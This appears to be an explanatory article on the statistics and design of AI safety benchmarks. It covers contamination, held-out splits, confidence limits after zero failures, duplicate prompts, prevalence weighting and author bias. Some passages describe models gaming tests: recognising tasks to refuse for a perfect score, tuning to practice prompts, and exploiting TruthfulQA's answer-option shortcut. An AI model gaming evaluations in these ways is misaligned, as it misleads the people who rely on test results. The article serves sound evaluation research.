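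MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone from publishing results from the practice test. This stops a company from advertising a score on prompts it has tuned its model to handle. It also stops outsiders from publishing the gap between a model's practice and official results, which would reveal such tuning.

AgentHarm has the strictest rule about logging. Its makers ran the private tasks on their own deployment of the models, under terms that kept the inputs from the models' developers. Under this rule, they cannot use the private tasks on a model available only through its developer's ordinary API.

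Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that memorising the public tasks would probably not help anyone cheat, because the scoring checks several steps of the agent's work. That is true of an agent trying to complete the task, but a model only has to recognise the task and refuse to get the safest possible score, so the private tasks matter more than this argument suggests.

MASK's makers were less strict with their held-out split. Their paper reports results on all 1,500 examples, including for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the held-out examples probably reached several companies' servers before the paper came out. The paper also combines the public and held-out results into one figure per model, so readers have no baseline for the gap between them. The split itself is well designed. Scale Labs reports that both parts came from the same collection process and pool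 of annotators, with tasks balanced across categories.

A benchmark's published size can change after release. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes AgentHarm as 176 cases from 44 scenarios in 8 categories, whereas the original paper lists 264 public test tasks in 11 categories. A score on the smaller set is not directly comparable with the refusal rates published at launch.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

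The case for secrecy is that developers adapt to whatever they can see. Truong and colleagues support it with economic models in which people who know exactly how they will be assessed put effort into improving their score rather than the quality it is meant to measure. They also point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software on images that the vendors never see.

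The case for openness is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in prompts they cannot read. A private set may contain harmless requests that a good model should answer, or it may favour a company that pays the testers. Truong and colleagues warn of this conflict of interest when one firm writes the test, runs it and sells related services. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that secrecy also makes testing slower and more expensive for people outside large companies.

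Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner guards the questions but publishes specifications and validation studies.

This is sensible for prompts but riskier for scorers, which they count as content. Scorers can disagree widely about the same answers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, so a reader who knows nothing about the scorer can hardly interpret the result. MLCommons does have a reason for keeping the details of its scorer secret, since a developer with a copy could use it to block every answer it marks as unsafe and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

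Three unknown authors cannot rely on an institution's reputation to earn trust. They could instead let an outside researcher read the private prompts under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When they retire and publish the prompts, readers can check the file against the hash to confirm that no prompts were swapped after the results came in. Keeping the prompts private only until a known date sacrifices much less scrutiny than never publishing them.

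### Other ways to release a suite

**Access on request** keeps prompts out of ordinary web scrapes and lets the makers attach conditions. MASK's dataset is restricted in this way, according to Inspect Evals' *MASK* page. Its weakness is that every approved user gets a readable copy.

**Encrypted release** lets anyone download the file, but only people with the key can read it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists it alongside access controls and terms that forbid derivative datasets. The tester still has to decrypt the prompts before sending them to a model, so encryption doesn't prevent them from being logged.

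**Regenerated prompts** replace the fixed list with new text for each test. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing safety prompts for models that accept both text and images. It replaces words, paraphrases, adds typos, mixes languages and alters or regenerates the images, then uses a model to check that the meaning is unchanged. On one existing suite, all 17 models scored 2.8 to 17.6 points lower on the new versions, where a higher score means safer.

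The score drops on SDEval do not measure leakage, although Wang and colleagues present it as a remedy for leaked data. Its typos, mixed languages and jailbreak tricks make prompts harder even for a model that has never seen the originals. A fairer test of memory would use only plain paraphrases and include models that predate the original prompts.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new requests instead of rewriting old ones. For its safety tests, a language model writes prompts based on a public collection of AI incidents, and automatic checks remove those that are off topic or have lost the harmful intent. The system then favours prompts on which a panel of models disagrees. This helps to rank models, but it makes the refusal rate on the selected prompts a poor guide to the rate on requests in general, and subtracting it from the rate on a published suite would not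 give a meaningful gap.

Regeneration also raises the question of whether two batches give the same ranking. Deniz and colleagues measure this with:

stability = (1 + τ) / 2

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A stability of 0.5 means that the two batches produced unrelated rankings.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose **contamination-resistant datasets**, which would publish prompts in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A transformer, the design behind most language models, stores vectors called keys and values for each token it reads. To write an answer, it needs only these vectors and the last token's state just before the final layer, whereas ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. The datasets would contain the stored vectors and that last state instead of the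 text. Testers would translate both for use with other models.

Storage is not an obstacle for a small suite. At the uncompressed rate that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite for Llama 2 7B, the vectors for 150 prompts of 20 tokens each would take about 1.5 gigabytes. Keeping the prompts secret is a bigger problem. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge attacks that recover the text from the stored vectors, though these work less well on many newer models. Anyone who can continue from the stored vectors might also be able to recover a prompt more simply, by adding an instruction to repeat it.

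The proposal has also not been tested on refusals. If translation garbles a harmful request, the model may give a useless answer, which a scorer could count as safe. Outsiders could not use the method on a closed model unless its provider accepted vectors instead of text.

These arrangements leave different types of contamination open:

| Arrangement | Direct contamination | Other types that it leaves open |
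|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | Blocked until the prompts reach a developer or leak | Derivative, temporal, distributional |
| Access on request | Open through approved users and providers' logs | Derivative, temporal, distributional |
| Encrypted release | Open once someone shares the text or tests a closed model | Derivative, temporal, distributional |
| SDEval's variants | Open, because a model may have trained on the originals | Derivative, temporal, distributional |
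| SSP-Bench's new prompts | Blocked while each batch is new | Derivative, through the public incident reports; temporal; distributional |
| Contamination-resistant datasets | Blocked unless someone recovers the text | Derivative, temporal, distributional |

Acquired contamination also remains possible if an agent has web access during the test. Even when the prompts are hidden, the agent may find the scam letters or news reports they were based on.

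Distributional contamination remains possible even with regenerated prompts, because they keep the stylistic patterns of the model that wrote them. One way to check for it is to have an outsider write part of the fraud suite's private set. But that part would not be a random draw from the same source, so a score gap might reflect the change of writer instead of exposure. It would be better to keep the random split for measuring exposure and report results on the outsider's prompts separately.

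## Coverage: how much a few prompts can stand for

Suppose a model refuses all 100 published prompts in the invented fraud suite. How far that result extends to other fraud requests depends on the number of prompts, which limits the precision of the estimated failure rate. It also depends on where the prompts came from, which determines their coverage, or how well they represent the range of situations the claim is about.

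### What zero failures in 100 prompts allows

If a model complies with a share p of fraud requests, and the n prompts are independent random draws from those requests, it refuses them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still produces this result one time in twenty is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n prompts in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 3% for 100 prompts, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000.

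The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limit is much higher because they contain fewer prompts. Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe answers on SimpleSafetyTests, so the limit is 3% for the whole suite but 14% for the 20 prompts on scams and fraud.

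Many evaluations instead report an error bar based on the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate. With no failures, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed answers, has the same problem, because resampling 100 refusals can only produce more refusals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested error bars based on the standard error on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

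Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With no failures, the Wilson interval's upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.7% for 100 prompts. This is slightly higher than the rule-of-three limit because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

### Rewordings and the effective sample

The fraud suite's 100 prompts are not independent, since they consist of 20 topics with five wordings each. The within-topic correlation measures how much this matters. It is 1 if the wordings of a topic always succeed or fail together, and 0 if two wordings of one topic are no more alike in outcome than prompts on different topics. Survey statisticians convert it into a design effect:

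design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

effective sample = n / design effect

Here m is the number of prompts per topic. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample is about 33, so the upper limit rises from 3% to 9%.

| Within-topic correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
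| 0.2 | 1.8 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 9% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 14% |

The 9% limit is cautious because it allows for the worst-case clustering of failures within topics. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for grouped outcomes, the limit would be about 6%.

More wordings would hardly help. With ten per topic, the suite would have 200 prompts but an effective sample of only 36, and no number of wordings could raise it above 40. Using the extra 100 prompts to cover 20 new topics would raise the effective sample to 67.

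Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) call it a particularly common error to treat students in the same class as independent. Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In their example, a correlation of 0.05 in groups of 20 almost doubles the number of students a study needs.

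For suites with some failures, the correction goes into the standard error:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts on the same topic, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the overall failure rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the simple ones. A factor of three gives a design effect of 9, so nine questions carry about as much information as one independent question.

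The authors still have to get the correlation from somewhere. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, calculates it by running the design effect formula backwards:

correlation = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1)

But if a model refuses every prompt, its results have no variation from which to calculate a design effect. The fraud suite's developers could estimate the correlation from weaker models that fail on some prompts, although a stronger model's failures may cluster differently. Without such data, they can report the limit for several correlations, as in the table above.

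### Near-duplicates in published suites

The fraud suite's makers at least know which prompts belong together, but other suites contain unlabelled near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts within AdvBench and within HarmBench and counted those whose similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate. Over 11% still had one at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies.

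There is no agreed similarity threshold for calling two prompts duplicates, so Golchin and Wetter compared each safety dataset with an equally large sample of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

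These shares alone don't determine the effective sample size, which also depends on how the matching prompts are grouped. At the 0.95 threshold, about 234 AdvBench prompts closely match at least one other. If they all form pairs, the suite has about 400 distinct requests, but if they form a few large groups, it has fewer than 300.

Near-duplicate prompts can reveal how sensitive a model is to wording, even though they add little coverage of the harm. In the insider-trading experiment by Aithos, for example, shortening the prompt was enough to change what Qwen 3 did. Golchin and Wetter go too far when they argue that one answer per group of near-duplicates is enough to judge how a model handles the shared intent, because this assumes that answers within a group are perfectly correlated. They also find that models often refuse these prompts because of their overtly alarming language, so the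 refusal rates may not carry over to neutrally worded requests.

### Which requests the limit applies to

The calculations above treat the prompts as random draws from a larger population of requests, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes as hypothetical and unseen. The fraud topics are not random draws, so the 9% limit applies at best to requests the same three people might just as easily have written, and it does not cover any scam they have never heard of.

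NIST's 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

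Suppose each of the 100 fraud prompts is run ten times and the model refuses all 1,000 times. The upper limit for the average failure rate on those prompts falls to 0.3%, but the limit for similar requests could stay at 9% because the extra runs added no new topics.

A suite's writers could draw their topics at random from a list that somebody else compiled, such as the types of fraud reported to a consumer agency. The prompts would then sample a real population, and the limit would apply to everything on the list, at least for requests in the writers' style. However, using a public list brings back the risk of derivative contamination.

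### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Most safety benchmarks cover a fairly narrow set of situations. In their review of 210 of them, Yu and colleagues found the following:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates | 166 | 79% |

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Besides the 170 on known risks, 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually ignore, and two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

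The 81% figure is a milder criticism of a small suite than it may seem, because a fixed list of prompts can contain only what its writers thought of. This is a problem mainly when they claim that the suite covers more. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify the risks they leave out. The fraud suite could state its limits in one sentence: the prompts are in English, each test is a single message, and none involves tools or disguises the request.

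Pass-fail rates also lose information, because a vague tip about invoices and a finished forgery each count as one failure. Graded scores would help, though few existing severity scales have a stated justification.

With a fixed number of prompts, covering more categories also means measuring each one less precisely. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) covers 335 narrow risk categories, 21 of them added since 2024 in response to newer laws and policies. The published evaluation gave each model two prompts per category in each of four languages, or 2,680 in all. That is plenty for an overall average, but a model that refuses both English prompts in a category might still comply with up to 78% of similar requests, by the same calculation that gives 3% for 100 prompts.

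### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

An average over categories treats a rare request as if it were as common as a frequent one. Yu and colleagues propose correcting this with:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real use that falls into the category, so the result estimates how often a user asks for something harmful and gets it. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024, a suite based on government and company policies, and prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million conversations with a public chatbot.

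Two of the four products in their main table do not follow from the formula:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed product | Recomputed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The cause seems to be a mix-up between two rows. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, so the correct products are 0.0115 and 0.0012. The main table swaps the refusal rates and products between the two rows but has the prevalences in the right ones. A copy of the paper from August 2026 still has the error. It matters because the main text names violence as the most exposed category, when exposure is six to ten times as high for sexual content.

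The method is sound, but it can change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking of models, though it does so only within a single category. On their appendix figures, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85% of requests across the four categories and Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. After weighting, Opus has the higher expected exposure, at 2.0% of queries compared with 1.4% for Llama, because it refuses fewer of the sexual requests, which are common.

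The weights are much less certain than the refusal rates. *WildChat* says that its users probably come largely from the IT community and that anonymity may attract people with toxic requests. An automatic classifier flagged 5.93% of its content as sexual, but only 0.08% of the content in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share. Weighting the appendix's refusal rates by ShareGPT's prevalences would make Claude 3 Haiku's exposure for sexual content less than twice its exposure for violence, instead of nearly ten times. The classifier also flags topics, and not every conversation on a flagged topic contains a request that a model should refuse.

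For the fraud suite, no such weight is available from *WildChat*, whose breakdown covers harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

Yu and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to prevalence, but this would work badly for a small suite. If 100 prompts were divided this way among *WildChat*'s five categories, about 78 would be about sexual content and at most one about self-harm. It seems better to give each category enough prompts for a useful estimate and then weight the results by prevalence, reporting the unweighted rates as well.

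Weighted results can also reflect a product's popularity more than its safety. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate the potential harm from inadequate answers to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated harm is about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate can help a regulator decide where to look first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two models.

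The frequency of failures also leaves out their severity, so Yu and colleagues estimate financial liability. They combine GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests with rough figures for jailbreak attempts, lawsuits, queries and damages, and estimate that a platform with 1,000 daily users would face a liability of about $10,000 a year. Typical damages in their data range from $345 to $2.9 million, so a more precise failure rate would barely improve the estimate.

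The review also suggests treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk. This is reasonable for harmful requests, since most test prompts are weaker than the attempts determined users make, but it is wrong for queries in general, most of which are harmless.

### Languages, conversations and agents

*AIR-BENCH Live* gives some idea of how much an English-only suite misses. It translated each prompt into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and scored answers from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. Most drops were much smaller, and three models did slightly better outside English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every language only because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached them.

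Across the 14 models, scores averaged about 0.03 lower in the other languages than in English. Replacing the 2024 prompts with newly written English ones lowered scores by 0.06, though public exposure of the older prompts might explain part of that. Language therefore seems to matter less than how people write the prompts, at least for three widely used languages. A model could do much worse in languages with little training data. Translation also keeps the original content, so a translated fraud suite would still miss scams that are common only in Brazil or Japan.

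Single messages are a poor model of how people use chatbots. *WildChat* reports that requests are often not explicit enough to answer in one turn, and that users commonly mix languages and change topics. Someone planning a fake charity appeal might first ask how real charities write to donors, then ask for a sample letter, and finally ask to change the bank details, without sending any message that looks like the blunt requests in the fraud suite.

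A user can also try again. If a model complies with 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that is tolerable for accidental misuse can therefore be too high to stop a persistent fraudster.

With agents, harm depends on what the system can do as well as on what it refuses. McGill NLP's *SafeArena Leaderboard* tracks both for agents that use the web. Among its 2024 models, Llama 3.2 90B refused less often than GPT-4o (14.0% versus 30.2%) but also completed fewer of the harmful tasks (11.2% versus 22.8%). This was mostly because Llama was worse at using the web. It completed only 8.4% of the safe tasks, compared with 34.4% for GPT-4o. If a developer improved Llama's web skills without changing its refusals, the model would probably complete more of the harmful tasks too.

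Yu and colleagues say that safety benchmarks leave weaknesses in tool use largely unexplored. Good results on existing agent tests may also not carry over to real use. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They describe their preliminary findings as consistent with field reports of a gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform in deployment.

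### What a single failure can establish

A failure is easier to interpret than a pass because a claim that a failure exists needs far less coverage than a claim that none does. One working phishing email is enough, however the authors chose the prompt and however many near-duplicates surround it. A small suite is also quite likely to find a common failure:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure, 100 independent prompts | Chance with an effective sample of 33 |
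|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 3% | 95% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3% |

Medical researchers treat reports of no harm with similar caution. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For the fraud suite, the equivalent questions are whether the judge recognises harmful answers, how many separate topics the suite covers, and whether anyone tried more than one message.

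Even the claim that a model gave at least one unsafe answer depends on the judge being right about that answer. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as unsafe, a model that refuses all 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one recorded failure. Someone should therefore read every answer the judge marks as unsafe, which takes little time when there are only a few.

A more serious objection is that we often already know a model can fail. If researchers can jailbreak nearly every model with enough effort, one more failure will surprise nobody, and the important questions are how often failures happen or how much effort they take. Narrow suites are most informative when they test plain requests that a model should always refuse, or a risk that nobody has tested before.

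Finding failures and estimating their rate require different prompts. To find failures, a team should choose requests it expects models to comply with, but the resulting failure rate will be too high to represent fraud requests in general. To estimate the rate, the team should draw topics at random from a defined list and keep even those that every model refuses. A team that wants to do both needs two sets of prompts and should report the results separately.

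## Author bias in prompts, rubrics and reporting

Author bias is a systematic effect on a suite's results caused by the choices of the people who built it. For example, authors who choose prompts to find failures inflate the failure rate. Bias can enter when authors choose the harm, write and filter the prompts, set the rubric and its threshold, pick the models, or decide what to publish.

If a tired annotator clicks the wrong box, a second annotator will usually catch the mistake. But if the fraud suite's three authors all assume that a vague tip about forging invoices is harmless, they will make the same assumption when they relabel the answers.

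People can also disagree in good faith about what counts as harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that model judges disagreed mostly about answers that give indirect help or that open with a disclaimer or safety warning. There is no agreed working definition of harmful compliance to settle such cases, so a strict team and a lenient one can both be reasonable. But a team's choice of standard affects the score, and readers who don't know which standard it used will attribute the effect to the model.

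Authors can bias their results without being dishonest. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) traces the concern to social science in the early 2010s, when researchers showed that undisclosed choices in an analysis can produce surprisingly many false positives. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers studies that use models to label data, uses its title term for wrong conclusions that researchers reach either by accident or on purpose.

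### Choosing the harm and writing the prompts

A team can measure the wrong thing without noticing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. One benchmark was supposed to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but the 500 items Gringras first chose turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention.

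Gringras replaced the items and kept the originals as a control. In a later comparison, five models averaged 77% on ten of the original items and 34% on 70 of the replacements. If the original items had been wrongly labelled as a test of sycophancy, the models would have looked far less sycophantic than they were.

People who write test questions also learn from earlier results which kinds work. Lin and colleagues wrote 380 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions after seeing which of their earlier ones fooled GPT-3, so that model's errors partly shaped their idea of a good question. Young's warning about self-written prompts is about the same habit.

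### Filtering against one model

Lin and colleagues selected the other 437 TruthfulQA questions by testing each candidate several times on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently answered correctly.

A filter like this makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each get half of a pool of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the authors keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores about 50%. The more another model's mistakes overlap with the first model's, the more the filter lowers its score.

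Lin and colleagues report average truth scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. The scores on the filtered questions follow by subtraction:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

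GPT-2 beats the much larger GPT-3 by 0.08 over all 817 questions but by only 0.01 on the unfiltered questions, so most of its lead comes from the filter. Haimes and colleagues later found that other GPT-3 models also did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones.

The filter also affects TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models are less truthful. Over all the questions, GPT-3's scores fall with each increase in model size. On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 model scores slightly higher than the next largest (0.28 against 0.26), though both still score lower than the two smallest. The finding therefore still holds, but less strongly. It also holds for GPT-J and its smaller relatives, which the filter did not target.

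The fraud suite would have the same problem if its authors kept only the requests that one model complied with. They could still use such a filter to find failures, but they should leave that model out of any ranking or, as Lin and colleagues did, publish results for the unfiltered prompts too.

### Prompts written by a language model

A language model that writes a test may write one that suits itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models each write 200 texts in each of four less common languages. All three then translated the texts into English, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written. The measure of self-favouring was:

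bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test. Claude Opus 4 had an average rank of 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two, which gives a bias of −0.55. To separate writing from scoring, Xu and colleagues also had an independent program score the translations:

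| Model | Bias when it only writes the test | Bias when it also scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

The effect was weaker in English. On open-ended English chat prompts, where each model both wrote and scored the test, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but still −0.21 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues also found less bias when the texts were more varied. GPT-4.1's bias from writing the test was −0.30 for the most repetitive quarter of the texts and −0.20 for the most varied quarter.

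Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, compared seven models' results on tests the models had written themselves with their results on tests written by humans. A model's advantage on its own test averaged about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong answer keys caused 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that writes a wrong key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. The topics and style of the questions explained the rest.

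Neither experiment used harmful requests, and a refusal suite has no answer key that could contain errors. Self-favouring is therefore probably small when one model writes English fraud prompts and an unrelated model does the judging. It could be much larger if the same model does both.

Models can also be lenient when they check their own prompts. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are flawed. Models approved 91.0% of the test items they had written themselves and 82.1% of those written by other models, although Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own. The benchmark therefore includes only items that every model approved.

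### Rubrics, thresholds and scorers

Suppose a model refuses 80 of the 100 published fraud prompts, gives vague tips in reply to 12 and writes usable forgeries for 8. Its unsafe rate is 20% if vague tips count as unsafe and 8% if they don't.

A severity scale avoids the single threshold but requires the authors to decide how much worse one grade is than another. Suppose a second model gives 30 vague tips and writes one forgery. If a tip counts as 1 point and a forgery as 2, the second model looks worse than the first, with 32 points against 28. If a forgery counts as 10, the second model looks much better, with 40 points against 92.

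Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 grade severity, and only 14 base the grades on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 use their authors' judgement or labels from a language model, or state no reason for the grades.

The choice of scorer can matter just as much. Before collecting data, Gringras published a dated plan (a preregistration) to score the refusal tests with a model judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule instead. Gringras compared the two and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the rate at which one scaffold leaked information between calls was 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the judge.

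### Choosing models and results

The same study shows that a scaffold's measured effect can depend heavily on which models a team tests. One scaffold splits each question into parts and combines the answers. On the sycophancy items, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across five models was 0.4 points. A team that had tested only one of the two named models could have reported a large effect in either direction, depending on which it chose.

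Leaving out a model can also change which effects are statistically significant. The other two scaffolds both lowered the average safety score across all the benchmarks by 0.8 points, each with a p-value of 0.017. Without Opus, the p-values rose to 0.16 and 0.086. The scaffold that splits questions lowered the score by 7.3 points with Opus and 5.6 without it, and the effect was significant in both cases.

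Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis and repeated it under 18 combinations of three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to count unreadable answers. The large effect was significant in all 18 combinations, while one small effect was significant in 15 and the other in 12. An author who published only one combination could have reported either small effect as significant or as not significant, depending on the combination.

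### A flaw in TruthfulQA's answer options

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which only one option is true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a test-taker can often find the true option without reading the question. For example, one question offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as the subject of a song. These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only true answer. When elimination fails, the option least like the others is usually right.

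Turner estimated that these two tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy on a set of 256 questions, where guessing would get about 22%. A program that used Gemini to apply them, without seeing the questions, reached 66.6%.

The options were similar because Lin and colleagues had written many paraphrases of each answer, a sensible way to help scorers recognise different wordings of the same free-form answer. In their original multiple-choice test, the model rated each option separately. The shortcut became available when other researchers began putting all the options in one prompt. Lin and colleagues had recruited an outside validator, but that person saw only one true and one false answer per question and so was unlikely to spot the shortcut.

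Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched where possible in format and length. Models scored very similarly on the two versions, and nearly all did better on the new one. Evans and colleagues argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if they had been exploiting its extra options.

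This argument rules out heavy use of the shortcut but not light use. Guessing gets half of the new questions right and only about 22% of the old ones, so a model could use the shortcut sometimes and still score higher on the new version. A model that applied the tricks as well as Turner's program whenever it didn't know the answer would have scored higher on the old version. Past scores were therefore probably close to accurate, even though the flaw could in principle have made them almost meaningless.

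Pairing the answers does not remove every clue. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answer pairs, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This imbalance is hard to avoid in a test of popular misconceptions, since the true answer often denies the misconception.

### Remedies and their costs

The fraud suite's authors could pay a bank investigator to write some of the topics. They should keep the brief short, because detailed instructions would pass on their own idea of fraud. Using several language models is cheaper. Yuan and colleagues had models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys, which brought the models' bias towards themselves close to zero. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, which mixing them cannot remove.

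If authors fix the rubric before they see any results, they can't move the threshold towards the answer they hoped for. The rubric may not fit answers that nobody foresaw, but they can reduce this risk by drafting it on answers from models they don't plan to report, and by rescoring everything if they have to change it later. Even then, a model judge may not follow the rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety in their instructions differed from the one they already applied.

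*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends preregistering the harm categories, the sampling method, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, and the decision criteria. Preregistration works in most sciences because the data don't exist when the plan is registered. With a language model, an author can run the whole suite in private, adjust it until the result looks good, and then register the plan.

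Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks where the true effect was zero. In one, models had to say whether a person or an AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. A set-up produced a false finding if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Set-ups that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce one on the next model 73.9% of the time. In the other task, which compared calories in food diaries, the figure was 72.7%.

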